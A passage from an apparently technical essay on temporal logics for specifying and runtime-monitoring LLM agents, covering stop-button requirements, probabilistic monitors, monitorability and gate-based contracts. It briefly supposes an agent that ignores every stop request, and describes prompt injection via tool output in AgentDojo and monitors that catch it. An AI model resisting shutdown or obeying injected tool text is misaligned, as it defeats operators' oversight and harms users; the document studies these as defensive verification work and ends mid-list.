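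Nobody yet has a procedure that decides, for any LTL formula, whether CTL can express it. Benerecetti and colleagues solved the problem for CTL with past operators, and reduced the original question to deciding when those operators can be eliminated. In LTL they always can be, but in CTL they cannot. Take the requirement that two health checks in a row eventually pass, F(p ∧ X p). With a past operator it is AF(p ∧ Y p). Without one, CTL has no equivalent, as Emerson and Halpern proved by constructing pairs of ever larger systems that disagree on the requirement but agree on every CTL formula up to a given length. (AF(p ∧ AX p) is too strong, because it needs a moment at which p is true and *every* possible next step keeps it true.)

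The modal mu-calculus includes all these logics. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, lists LTL, CTL and CTL\* among the logics that a variant of it embeds. It replaces paths with single steps and recursion. ◇φ means that some next state satisfies φ, and □φ that every next state does. The operators min X and max X pick out the smallest and the largest set of states that solve an equation in X. C4 becomes

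max X. ((min Y. (stop ∨ ◇Y)) ∧ □X)

On a finite system, a program can solve the equations by repetition. For the system with the deaf state, the inner part starts with no states. The first round adds *stopped*, the second adds *working*, which has a step to *stopped*, and the third adds nothing. The outer part starts with all three states. It first removes *deaf*, because the inner part did not add it, and then *working*, because it has a step to *deaf*. This leaves only *stopped*, so C4 is false at *working*, where the agent starts.

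*Adventures in Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) gives formulas of this kind a second meaning, in which each formula defines a set of traces. A "possible" step is then the step that the trace takes next.

The mu-calculus is strictly more expressive than CTL\*. For example, the formula max X.(p ∧ □□X) means that p is true after every even number of steps, which no CTL\* formula can express. Wolper showed that LTL cannot express this property. In a system where every state has only one successor, the path quantifiers A and E make no difference, so CTL\* can express no more than LTL can.

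### The same traces with different choices

Two versions of the shop's agent handle a complaint. The first looks up the order and then decides whether to pay a refund or escalate to a human. The second decides before the lookup. Both produce the same two traces, a lookup followed by a refund and a lookup followed by an escalation. But AG(lookup → EX escalate) is true only of the first, because the second cannot escalate after the lookup once it has decided on a refund.

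The difference becomes visible when something interferes. For example, if the refund tool rejects the call, the first agent can still escalate, but the second has no other action available. A test suite that compares only the traces of undisturbed sessions will never detect this difference.

*Bisimulation* is a stricter notion of sameness that separates the two agents. A relation between the states of two systems is a bisimulation if, whenever it relates s to t:

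- the same atoms are true at s and t;
- for every step from s to some s′, there is a step from t to some t′ that the relation pairs with s′;
- the same holds with the two systems exchanged.

Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them. This can be pictured as a game in which a challenger makes a step in either system and a defender must match it in the other. Here the challenger moves the second agent to its "lookup, refund chosen" state, and the defender must reply by moving the first agent to its only lookup state. The challenger then switches systems and lets the first agent escalate, which the defender cannot match.

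Bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas of CTL, CTL\* and the mu-calculus. Browne, Clarke and Grumberg proved in the 1980s that whenever two states in finite systems are not bisimilar, some CTL formula is true at only one of them. So although CTL\* can define more properties than CTL, it cannot distinguish any two finite systems that CTL cannot. Janin and Walukiewicz showed that the mu-calculus can define every property that monadic second-order logic (first-order logic with quantifiers over sets of states) can define, provided that the property never separates bisimilar states.

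Which picture fits an LLM agent depends on what counts as its state. If the agent writes a plan into its context before the first call, an atomic proposition could represent that plan, and the two agents would then have different traces.

### The dispute over which view suits specification

Lamport's *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"* (1980) followed a seminar on Pnueli's logic around 1978, where, he later recalled, the meanings of "always" and "eventually" confused people. The paper interprets the same formulas in two ways. In linear time, a formula describes a single run, and "sometime p" is equivalent to "not never p". In branching time, a formula describes a state with many possible futures. "Sometime p" then means that p holds at some point in every future (AF p), while "not never p" means only that p holds at some point in at least one future (EF p). Lamport proved that each interpretation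 can express something the other cannot, and argued that linear time is better for concurrent programs.

Lamport's argument depends on what the branches represent. A nondeterministic algorithm in the textbook sense explores all its alternatives and succeeds if one of them does, so EF is the right operator for it. In a model of a concurrent program, the branches represent different orders in which the steps might happen, only one of which will occur. Proofs about such programs also depend on *fairness*: a process that is ready infinitely often must eventually get its turn. The linear formula for this is F G ¬ready ∨ F chosen, and Lamport's branching logic cannot express it. Nor does that logic support a common form of proof, which shows that p must happen by assuming that it never does and deriving a contradiction. The proof relies on "eventually p or always not p", which is true of every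 run, whereas AF p ∨ AG ¬p is false in many systems. Lamport also anticipated the reply that a bigger logic could contain both readings. He thought it a mistake to value expressive power for its own sake, since a logic should hide irrelevant detail, and he left out X for the same reason.

Emerson and Halpern accepted Lamport's theorems but still built the larger logic, CTL\*. They pointed out that his proofs relied on sets of runs that no ordinary transition graph generates, and they reproved the results for systems defined by such graphs. Their main objection was that he had compared two small languages and drawn a conclusion about branching time in general. CTL\* expresses fairness as A(F G ¬ready ∨ F chosen) and the proof principle as A(F p ∨ G ¬p), which is always true. They agreed that linear time is generally adequate for verifying an existing concurrent program. But a complete specification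 of a program meant to offer alternatives has to require that the alternatives exist, and expressing that requirement takes the path quantifier E.

By 2001, CTL was the dominant specification language in industry. In *Branching vs. Linear Time: Final Showdown*, Vardi argued that engineers find CTL unintuitive, that it is poorly suited to reasoning about a system one component at a time, and that it does not fit methods that test a design by simulating individual runs. The first problem can be seen in two CTL formulas that are easy to confuse, AX AF p and AF AX p. In LTL, their counterparts X F p and F X p are equivalent, and both mean that p is true at some later position. In CTL, AX AF p has that meaning for all runs, but AF AX p requires every run to reach a moment when all possible next steps lead to p. Vardi also considered LTL insufficient and wanted a more expressive linear language.

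For the shop, Vardi's point about simulation matters most, because most evidence about LLM agents consists of recorded sessions, and no number of them can establish C4. A defender of branching time can answer that C4 is still a reasonable requirement and that no linear formula expresses it. Each side is right about some of the constraints. Linear formulas suit C1 and C3, which constrain what the agent does in a run. C4 constrains the design of the software around the agent (the tools, the gate and the stop mechanism). Engineers can model that software as a fairly small transition system in which the LLM may emit any call at any moment, and then check AG EF stop on it.

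### Who can stop the agent?

AG EF stop can be true even when the agent controls whether it stops. The formula requires only that a stop is possible from every reachable state, and it counts futures in which the agent chooses to stop itself. Suppose that the stop button only sends a request, and that the agent shuts down if it acknowledges the request. Then AG EF stop is true even for an agent that in practice ignores every request, as long as the model always allows it to acknowledge one.

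Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman set out in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), can state who has the power to bring something about. At every state, all agents choose their moves simultaneously, and the combination of moves determines the next state. A *strategy* for an agent is a rule that gives its move after each possible history. For a group of agents, or coalition, C:

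⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ is true at a state if the agents in C have strategies that make ψ true of every resulting run, whatever the other agents do.

As in CTL, each temporal operator in ATL has a quantifier directly in front of it, and ATL\* removes this restriction. CTL is a special case of ATL. The empty coalition controls nothing, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ means that ψ is true of every run, which is A ψ. The coalition of all agents can pick any run, so its operator is E.

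With the human operator as one of the agents, C4 becomes

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stop

This formula is false for the system with the polite stop button, because the agent can refuse forever. It is true if pressing the button ends the process whatever the agent does, which is presumably what anyone who asks for C4 has in mind.

ATL also covers agents that depend on each other. Suppose two agents share a lock on an order record, and each chooses in every round whether to hold or release it. If both hold it, their changes collide. If neither does, the lock lapses and an outside process can take it.

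| | Agent 2 holds | Agent 2 releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 holds** | unsafe | safe |
| **Agent 1 releases** | safe | unsafe |

Agents 1 and 2 can keep the record safe together, for example if agent 1 always holds and agent 2 always releases, so ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G safe is true. Neither can do so alone, because the other might make the same choice, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G safe and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩G safe are both false. Agent 2 cannot force a collision or a lapse, since agent 1 might make the opposite choice every time. If agent 2 could see agent 1's choice before making its own, it could keep the record safe alone. In CTL, one can state only that some runs are safe and others are not, which is true whether the agents choose at the same time or in turn.

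These strategies are defined for agents that see the whole state. Suppose the shop's agent runs on one of two servers, each with its own stop button, and the operator has a single try and cannot tell which server is in use. One of the buttons works in each state, but the operator must press the same button in both because they look the same. A sensible definition therefore allows only strategies that do this. That restriction alone is too weak, because "press button 1" satisfies it and succeeds if the agent is on server 1, so ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X stop would still be true there. The definition must also require the strategy to succeed from every state that the operator cannot rule out, which makes the formula false in both states. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2003) added knowledge operators to ATL, so that a formula can describe what an agent knows as well as what it can do.

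### When the agent samples its actions

An LLM usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution. Unless the deployment cuts off unlikely tokens, every token has some chance of being picked, and so does almost every sequence of tool calls. We therefore learn very little from knowing that a behaviour is possible. EF p is true for nearly any p that the tools permit, and AG p is false for nearly any p that the tools and the gate do not enforce. If an agent has a tool for shutting itself down but uses it only once in a billion sessions, that tool still helps to make AG EF stop true.

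Hansson and Jonsson introduced probabilistic CTL (PCTL), which replaces A and E with probability thresholds. Its models are *Markov chains*, transition systems in which the probabilities of the steps leaving each state add up to 1. P₍≥θ₎[ψ] is true at a state if a run from that state satisfies ψ with probability at least θ.

A threshold of 1 differs from A. Suppose that a working agent stops with probability 0.1 at each step. AF stop is false, because in one possible run the agent works forever. But the probability that it is still working after n steps is 0.9ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0, so P₍≥₁₎[F stop] is true. The same happens in every finite Markov chain where a stop remains reachable from every state: the agent stops with probability 1. So on a finite chain C4 guarantees a stop almost surely, but perhaps only after years. (The guarantee can fail for an agent whose state includes its entire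 history, because the chain is then infinite and the chance of stopping may dwindle as the history grows.)

An operator needs a deadline and a probability threshold. The constraint could require P₍≥₀.₉₉₎[F₍≤₁₀₎ stop] at every reachable state, meaning that the agent stops within ten steps with a probability of at least 99%. The agent in the example fails this requirement because its probability of stopping within ten steps is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. It would need 44 steps to reach 99%. The chain also treats the operator's decision to press the button as random, so a serious version of the constraint should start from the moment of the press.

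*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses PCTL to warn of trouble before it happens. Its monitor learns a Markov chain of the agent's behaviour from recorded runs. A domain expert chooses a few yes-or-no conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and each combination of answers becomes a state. The probability of a step is roughly its share of the recorded steps from that state. In one household task, for instance, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 steps from the state where it was in the kitchen with the stove off, or about 17%. The method adds 1 to the count of every step that the expert considers feasible, so that the chain doesn't treat such a step as impossible just because nobody has observed it.

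The requirement AG ¬unsafe is equivalent to the LTL formula G ¬unsafe, so the branching adds nothing here. Instead, the monitor uses probabilities. At each step, it looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state onwards, and if this is below a threshold θ, it intervenes by stopping the agent or adding a warning to its prompt. This probability is informative only if runs can end safely, because in a finite chain where an unsafe state is reachable from every state, the probability of avoiding it forever is 0.

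Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o mini, a small model even when they ran the tests:

| Intervention | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings clearly gave the better trade-off between safety and task completion, cutting unsafe outcomes by about 65% while keeping about 80% of the completed tasks. Dantas and colleagues cite the 65% in their survey as evidence for runtime monitoring, but it should be reported with the completion rate. The strictest stopping rule nearly eliminated unsafe outcomes, but it nearly eliminated completed tasks too. About 87% of the tasks ended as neither unsafe nor completed, assuming that no run counts as both.

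The choice of threshold mattered even more in a second set of tests, on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use an LLM. At θ = 0.7, the monitor gave its longest warning, 38.66 seconds before a collision, but it also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, depending on the scenario.

The probabilities themselves may be inaccurate, because Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs. They calculated that guaranteeing estimates within 0.1 of the true values, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and 100,000 runs for the household tasks. They set the model's temperature to 0, which makes it pick the most likely token each time, so the variation between runs presumably came mostly from sources other than sampling. A deployment at a higher temperature would need a new chain.

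The guarantee also assumes that the future depends only on the current state of the chain. If the chosen conditions leave out something relevant, more runs will not help. For C1, a chain that does not record whether the user has logged out would merge situations where reading the account is fine with those where it is a violation, and give both the same probability. Wang and colleagues handle deadlines in traffic rules by adding a countdown to the state, and adding a login flag would similarly solve this problem for C1.

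## What can a monitor conclude from a single run?

A monitor reads a run that is still going on, so it has to allow for every way the run might continue. A prefix is *good* for a formula if every infinite continuation of it satisfies the formula, and *bad* if none does. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart used these notions, which come from Kupferman and Vardi, to define LTL₃, a three-valued version of LTL. Its verdict is "satisfied" on a good prefix, "violated" on a bad one and "undecided" on any other. The first two verdicts are final because a good or bad prefix remains so however the run continues.

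"Undecided" is not very informative for an operator who wants to know whether a ticket is open right now. The same three authors therefore proposed a four-valued version, which replaces "undecided" with two provisional verdicts. It evaluates the formula as if the run had ended at the current position, and gives "satisfied so far" or "violated so far". These are the verdicts on the shop's log for C1, for the formula ¬access U login and for C3 with a single ticket:

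| Position | Atom true here | C1 | ¬access U login | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | open | satisfied so far | violated so far | violated so far |
| 1 | login | satisfied so far | **satisfied** | violated so far |
| 2 | access | satisfied so far | satisfied | violated so far |
| 3 | logout | satisfied so far | satisfied | violated so far |
| 4 | access | **violated** | satisfied | violated so far |

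A monitor can never give C1 a final verdict of "satisfied", because the user can always log out and the agent can then read the account. It can never give C3 a final verdict of either kind. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) explains why this holds for every rule of the form "each request eventually gets an answer". Whatever has happened so far, a continuation with only requests violates the rule, and one with only answers satisfies it.

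For C3, the operator can tell from the provisional verdict whether the ticket is still open. For G F report, the verdict is nearly meaningless. On a finite trace the formula depends only on the last position, so if an agent reports at every second step, the verdict changes with every event.

### Why verdicts do not combine

Before a run begins, X a ∨ X ¬a is certain to be true, since a will either be true at position 1 or not. LTL₃ therefore gives the verdict "satisfied", although X a and X ¬a are each undecided. X b ∨ X ¬c also has two undecided parts, but it is undecided itself, because c might be true at position 1 and b false. So the verdict on an "or" can't be computed from the verdicts on its parts alone.

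The same is true of "and", where it can leave an agent stuck. Suppose one rule says that the next action after a refund is a confirmation to the customer, and another says that it is an entry in the accounts. Just after a refund, each rule is undecided on its own, but their conjunction is already violated because no single action can be both. A gate that monitors the rules separately therefore allows the refund and then blocks every action the agent tries, while a gate that monitors their conjunction blocks the refund.

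Bauer and his colleagues concluded that LTL₃ could not have an inductive semantics, which builds the meaning of a formula from the meanings of its parts. Amjad and colleagues showed that this holds only if the meaning of a part is its verdict. They instead give each formula two sets, one of traces that establish it and one of traces that refute it, and both sets can contain finite and infinite traces. Negation swaps the sets. For "A or B", the establishing set is the union of the establishing sets of A and B, plus every prefix whose infinite continuations all lie in that union.

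The extra step adds the empty prefix for X a ∨ X ¬a but not for X b ∨ X ¬c. The traces that establish X a are those with a at position 1, and the traces that establish X ¬a are those that have a position 1 without a. Their union contains every trace with at least two positions, so it contains every infinite continuation of the empty prefix. For X b ∨ X ¬c, some infinite continuations have c but not b at position 1, and these establish neither disjunct.

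Amjad and colleagues also proved that the infinite traces in the two sets are exactly those that satisfy or violate the formula in ordinary LTL, and they checked the proof in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. LTL₃ is therefore a more detailed presentation of LTL, not a separate logic.

### What "monitorable" means

The weakest definition usually goes under the names of Pnueli and Zaks, who published it in 2006. A property is *weakly monitorable* if at least one finite prefix is good or bad. C1 qualifies and C3 does not. But some properties that qualify are hardly worth monitoring, such as

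G F report ∨ X login

If the event at position 1 is a login, the formula is permanently satisfied. Otherwise only G F report remains, which no prefix can decide. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart call a prefix *ugly* if no finite continuation of it is good or bad. Under their definition, a property is monitorable only if it has no ugly prefixes, so that a verdict always remains possible.

This stricter definition suits a company manual better because a manual of monitorable rules is then itself monitorable. Amjad and colleagues prove that if two properties have no ugly prefixes, neither do their conjunction, disjunction or negations. Weak monitorability is not always preserved under conjunction. The formula above and G F report ∨ X ¬login are both weakly monitorable, but their conjunction is equivalent to G F report, which is not.

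At the other extreme, a property is *strongly monitorable* if every run has a good or bad prefix. C1 is not strongly monitorable, because a run that satisfies C1 forever never gets a final verdict. If there are finitely many possible events, a strongly monitorable property can depend only on the first n events, for some fixed n. Otherwise there would be undecided prefixes of every length, and with finitely many choices at each step, some infinite run would have only undecided prefixes. For example, "a login occurs within the first ten events" is strongly monitorable, but "a login occurs eventually" is not.

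All this assumes that runs are infinite. If a session may end at any moment, even the ten-event rule is no longer strongly monitorable. A session with no events breaks the rule, so a monitor would have to reject the empty prefix, and because verdicts are final, it would then reject every run. Adding an explicit "session closed" event that repeats forever after a session ends makes all runs infinite again.

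### Detecting every violation

Having no ugly prefixes is still a weak guarantee for anyone who wants to catch offenders. Consider the rule that the agent either never pays a refund or sends a confirmation at some point:

G ¬refund ∨ F confirm

Any prefix becomes good once a confirmation follows, so no prefix is ugly. The rule also has no bad prefixes, so a monitor can never report that an agent broke it.

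Aceto and colleagues define monitorability by what the monitor detects. A monitor is *sound* for a formula if its final verdicts are never wrong. It is *violation-complete* if it rejects every run that violates the formula, *satisfaction-complete* if it accepts every run that satisfies it, and *complete* if it does both. They call a formula partially monitorable if some sound monitor is violation-complete or satisfaction-complete for it. The refund-or-confirmation rule is not partially monitorable, because a run with neither refunds nor confirmations satisfies it but has no good prefix.

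| Requirement | C1 | C3 | G ¬refund ∨ F confirm | Login within ten events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some prefix is good or bad | yes | no | yes | yes |
| No prefix is ugly | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Every violating run has a bad prefix | yes | no | no | yes |
| Every run has a good or bad prefix | no | no | no | yes |

The third row is Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property. Aceto and colleagues also found a way to see from the way a formula is written whether it passes. They work in Hennessy-Milner logic with recursion, the variant of the mu-calculus whose formulas they also read over single traces. It has two operators for the next event:

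- [A]φ is true if the next event is not in the set A, or φ is true after it.
- ⟨A⟩φ is true if the next event is in A and φ is true after it.

Three fragments of the logic match the three kinds of complete monitor. Formulas without recursion have complete monitors. Formulas whose only recursion is max X have violation-complete monitors, and formulas whose only recursion is min X have satisfaction-complete ones. C1 belongs to the max fragment. If the possible events are *open*, *close*, *login*, *logout* and *access*, it becomes

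max X. ([access] false ∧ [open, close, logout] X ∧ [login] max Y. ([logout] X ∧ [open, close, login, access] Y))

X describes the state in which nobody is logged in, and Y describes the state in which somebody is. The monitor, derived directly from the formula, moves between these two states as users log in and out, and gives the verdict "violated" if an access occurs while nobody is logged in.

Any formula of the full logic that has a sound and violation-complete monitor is equivalent to one in the max fragment, and corresponding results hold for the other two fragments. Max formulas are therefore enough for a specifier who wants every violation to be detectable. C3 needs a max for "always" and a min inside it for "eventually", and no equivalent formula avoids the min.

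The result extends beyond this logic to any complete monitors whose verdicts are final and depend on finite prefixes, but not to all such partial monitors, because those with unlimited memory can detect more. For example, a counter can detect every violation of the rule that refunds never outnumber purchases, but no formula of this logic expresses that rule.

### Deadlines

Adding a deadline to C3 turns it into a safety property. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) extends the max and min results to logics with time, and derives a simple test for formulas of metric temporal logic. The test takes a formula written using only "until", "not" and "and", and counts the negations that apply to each "until" that has no time limit. A monitor can detect every violation if all the counts are odd, and every satisfaction if they are all even.

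Since G φ means ¬(true U ¬φ), C3 for a single ticket is

¬(true U (open ∧ ¬(true U close)))

The outer "until" is under one negation and the inner one is under two, so C3 fails both halves of the test. If tickets must close within 30 days, the inner "until" has a time limit and no longer counts. Only the outer one still counts, so a monitor can detect every late ticket. A rule with no unlimited "until", such as "a login within 60 seconds of the start", passes both halves, and a monitor can always determine whether a run satisfies it.

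Here too, the timestamps must keep advancing. If no other events occur, a real monitor needs something like the daily clock event to detect a missed deadline.

### One run and the stop button

A monitor that observes only one run cannot determine whether an agent satisfies C4, because C4 concerns runs that did not happen. The observed run could have come from an agent that can stop after every event, or from the same agent with an added deaf state that this run never entered. Only the first satisfies C4, and even observing the whole infinite run would not distinguish the two agents.

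Aceto and colleagues cite an earlier result that, in branching time, only formulas true of all systems or of none have complete monitors. To see why, suppose a complete monitor accepts one system after some run and rejects another after a different run. A third system could begin by choosing to behave like one or the other. It could produce both runs, so the monitor would both accept and reject it, and one of those verdicts would be wrong.

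Even a formula without recursion can mean different things for a run and for a system. For a single run, `[refund][refund] false` means that the run does not begin with two refunds, which a monitor can settle after two events. As a statement about a system, it means that *no* run begins with two refunds. A session that begins with a lookup gives no evidence about whether the agent could have begun with two refunds instead.

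A single run can still be enough to confirm some properties or refute others. If it reaches p, it confirms EF p and refutes AG ¬p. C4 puts an EF inside an AG, so confirming it would require information about every reachable state, and refuting it would require showing that some reachable state has no path to a stop.

Operators can instead monitor the rule that the agent stops within ten seconds whenever someone presses the stop button. This rule is linear and has a deadline, so every failure shows up in the log. But the log only shows how the agent responded at the moments when someone pressed the button, which is a reason to run regular drills at different stages of a task.

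### Stopping, suppressing and inserting

A monitor placed between the agent and its tools can prevent violations as well as report them. In 2000, Schneider showed that a monitor whose only power is to stop a run can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor can therefore enforce C1 but not C3. For any property that is not a safety property, some run violates it even though every prefix of that run could still be extended to an acceptable one. The monitor must either stop this run while an acceptable continuation is still possible or let the violation happen.

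A monitor that gates an agent's actions can enforce a safety property only if it can prevent the violating event. "Notify the user within 30 days" is a safety property, but the monitor cannot stop day 31 from arriving. If the agent has not notified the user by day 30, stopping it then would guarantee the violation.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *edit automata* can also suppress an action while letting the run continue, and can insert actions of their own. For the 30-day rule, such a monitor can send the notification itself on day 29. For C3, it can close ticket T9 when the session ends. The run then satisfies the formula, although the customer's problem may be no closer to being solved.

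In principle, an edit automaton could enforce C3 without inserting calls the agent did not request. It would hold back the call that opens a ticket until the agent also tried to close it, then carry out both. This rarely works with tool calls, because the agent needs the ticket number that the first call returns to make the second.

Cassar lists two requirements that earlier work places on an enforcer. It should be *sound*, so that its output always satisfies the property, and *transparent*, so that it leaves acceptable runs unchanged or at least equivalent. Soundness alone is too easy to achieve, since a gate that suppresses every call enforces C1. Designers of edit automata also have to work out where to suppress actions and where to insert them. Cassar removes this burden for a safety fragment of Hennessy-Milner logic with recursion by automatically translating its formulas into enforcers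 that suppress actions, and proves that these enforcers are sound and transparent.

### Contracts for agents

ContrAgent, the gate that Xiao and colleagues tested on customer-service agents, combines most of these ideas. Each of its rules is a *contract* with two LTLf formulas. The *assumption* describes what the agent's environment must do, and the *guarantee* describes what the agent must do in return. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee that refunds stay within the authorised limit. The agent's side covers its calls, their arguments and the number of calls, while the environment's side covers tool results, user input, permissions and other agents' actions. This separation keeps an operator from blaming the agent for a broken service.

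The verdicts on each formula are again four-valued, but they look at finite continuations where Bauer and his colleagues looked at infinite ones. A formula is permanently violated if every finite continuation violates it. From the two formulas' verdicts, the contract gets one of three values:

- *Idle*: the assumption is permanently violated, so the agent owes nothing.
- *Fail*: the guarantee is permanently violated and the assumption is not.
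- *Active*: neither has happened yet, although an obligation may be outstanding.

The choice of finite continuations affects formulas with a strong "next". An example is G(frozen → X frozen), the rule that a frozen account stays frozen. In the older scheme, the first freeze leaves this formula only "violated so far". With finite continuations, the violation is permanent, because no finite trace that contains a freeze satisfies the formula. A gate that followed the definition exactly would therefore block the freeze itself. Using weak "next" avoids this.

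Each formula translates into a finite automaton, but the gate doesn't build the automata in full. After each event, it rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run still has to satisfy, and reports a violation when this simplifies to "false". Its reports are always correct, but they can come late because the simplifier may not recognise a contradiction at once. By then, the gate has already let through the call that made the violation inevitable.

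When a proposed call would permanently violate a contract, the gate drops the call from the trace and sends the agent an explanation, for example that the agent must check the policy first. A contract can also redirect the call to a safer alternative or pass it to a human. If a tool's result violates an assumption, the gate can withhold the result from the agent, but this does not undo what the tool did.

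The theorem that live and offline verdicts agree for safety properties also requires the complete trace to satisfy the assumption. Suppose a contract assumes that the payment service never goes down, and during a recorded session the agent pays too large a refund an hour before an outage. The contract's value is "fail" at the refund but "idle" at the end of the session, because the outage made the assumption false. The offline verdict therefore doesn't count the refund as a violation, although a live gate would have blocked it. For an irreversible payment, the live verdict seems better.

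Because the gate checks each contract separately, it can also miss a conflict like the one between the two refund rules. Xiao and colleagues look for conflicts in advance by testing whether all the assumptions and guarantees can be true together. The two refund rules pass this test, since a session without refunds satisfies both. Catching the conflict would take an additional test that includes a refund.

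The evaluation covers four benchmarks. In the live SOPBench test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had 40 tasks in each domain, the gate also competed with two other ways of getting the agent to follow procedures:

| Setting | Success on permitted tasks | Correct blocking on forbidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No procedures given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second LLM judges each call | 24% | 98% |
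| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The prompt and the second LLM made the agent safer mainly by sacrificing permitted tasks. On tasks with ten or more constraints, the success rate fell to 18% when the procedures were in the prompt. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt's rate of correct blocking fell from 94% to 45%. The gate's rate stayed at 98%, though its success rate fell from 90% to 68%. SOPBench favoured the gate because it supplies its procedures as explicit constraint graphs, from which the researchers compiled the contracts.

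The same contracts did worse on a replay of recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models. False alarms were below 1% for 19 of the models, but the contracts caught only about 75% of the unsafe runs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash they caught 55%, the lowest of any model. At that rate, correct blocking in the live test would have risen from 32% to only about 69%, not 98%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules their contracts don't cover, but this doesn't explain why the live test went so much better. Perhaps the recorded runs contained subtler violations.

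AgentDojo tests *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a tool returns. Here the contracts block a call with side effects if its target came from a tool's output and is not among the task's legitimate targets. In replays of runs from 22 models, this cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. On GPT-4o, under the benchmark's main attack, the share fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the completion rate on tasks without an attack fell only slightly, from 72.6% to 71.8%. With an existing defence that uses an LLM to remove unneeded tools, 6.84% of attacks succeeded, with the same completion rate.

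The contracts' lists of legitimate targets also came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real deployment would not have. A second set of contracts, learned from the recorded attacks, brought GPT-4o's figure down to 0.79%, but the researchers tested it on those same attacks and describe the result as only a diagnostic. Of the attacks that got past the first set, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only made the agent give a false answer, which a monitor of tool calls cannot detect.

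R-Judge is a set of 571 recorded interactions that an evaluator must classify as safe or unsafe. The contracts flagged 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records they flagged were unsafe. Their F₁ score, which combines these two rates, was 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for a human baseline. AgentAuditor, an LLM judge that uses a memory of earlier cases, did better than the contracts.

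On the fourth benchmark, τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 scored zero because of a single rule, which bans combining a message and a tool call in one turn. When Xiao and colleagues left out that rule, the share of tasks the model completed in all four attempts without a violation rose to 59% in retail, 26% in airline and 19% in telecom. When only outcomes counted, the shares were 60%, 36% and 25%.

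## How can a constraint tie together the same user, order or file across a run?

The first half of C2 requires the authenticated user to own the order the agent refunds. In this invented conversation, two people use the same chat window one after the other. Order B2 is for two lamps, which the agent can refund separately.

| Position | Minute | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | login(Ana) |
| 1 | 2 | record(B2, Ana) |
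| 2 | 5 | refund(B2) |
| 3 | 9 | logout(Ana) |
| 4 | 11 | login(Ben) |
| 5 | 12 | refund(B2) |

The event record(B2, Ana) means that the agent read the record of order B2, which named Ana as the owner. The first refund is proper, but the second breaks C2 because Ben does not own the order.

No LTL formula over the plain atoms *login*, *logout*, *record* and *refund* can express this. If Ana herself had logged back in at position 4, the second refund would be proper, but the trace of atoms would be the same.

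One remedy is to use a separate atom for each user, each order and each pair of the two, such as *login_Ana*, *refund_B2* and *record_B2_Ana*. The formula then lists every user who might own each order, so this works only if the writer knows all the pairs beforehand. A shop with 1,000 customers and 5,000 orders needs five million pairs, and the formula is out of date as soon as somebody registers or buys something.

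### First-order temporal logic

First-order temporal logic uses variables instead. With x for an order and u for a user, the ownership half of C2 becomes:

G ∀x (refund(x) → ∃u (O record(x, u) ∧ (¬logout(u) S₍<₃₀₎ login(u))))

O φ ("once φ") abbreviates true S φ and means that φ is true now or was true earlier. The formula requires that whenever the agent refunds an order, some user who has been listed as the owner in the order's record is logged in. The subscript adds the rule that logins expire after 30 minutes. The agent must also have looked up the order, which would be unnecessary if the formula could refer directly to the shop's database.

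Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008), in *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties*, use a language with the following grammar, written here in the notation of the earlier formulas:

φ ::= r(t₁, …, tₙ) | t = t′ | t < t′ | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ∃x φ | Y_I φ | X_I φ | φ S_I φ | φ U_I φ

Each t is a variable or a constant, r is a predicate such as *record*, and I is a time interval. A position of the trace has a timestamp and, for each predicate, a set of tuples of which it is true. At position 1 above, the set for *record* contains only (B2, Ana). A formula is true or false at a position for a given assignment of values to its variables:

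- r(t₁, …, tₙ) is true at i if the tuple of values belongs to r's set at i.
- ∃x φ is true at i if φ is true at i for at least one value of x.

The other operators keep their earlier meanings, with I limiting the time between the positions they connect. ∀x φ abbreviates ¬∃x ¬φ.

Variables also fix C3. The formula G ∀t (open(t) → F close(t)) requires every opened ticket t to be closed eventually, so closing one ticket no longer satisfies the constraint for two open tickets.

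### Running the monitor

Basin and colleagues' monitor accepts formulas of the form G φ in which every future operator inside φ has a finite time limit. If φ refers to future events, the monitor waits until it has read enough of the run to evaluate φ. All these formulas express safety properties, but some first-order safety properties cannot be written in this form, whereas every LTL safety property can.

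The method keeps a table for each temporal subformula, holding the values that currently satisfy it. For ¬logout(u) S₍<₃₀₎ login(u), each row has a user and the time since that user's login. At each event, the monitor updates the table in three steps:

1. It removes every user for whom ¬logout(u) is now false.
2. It adds the elapsed time to the remaining rows and removes any that have reached 30 minutes.
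3. It adds every user who has just logged in, with an age of 0.

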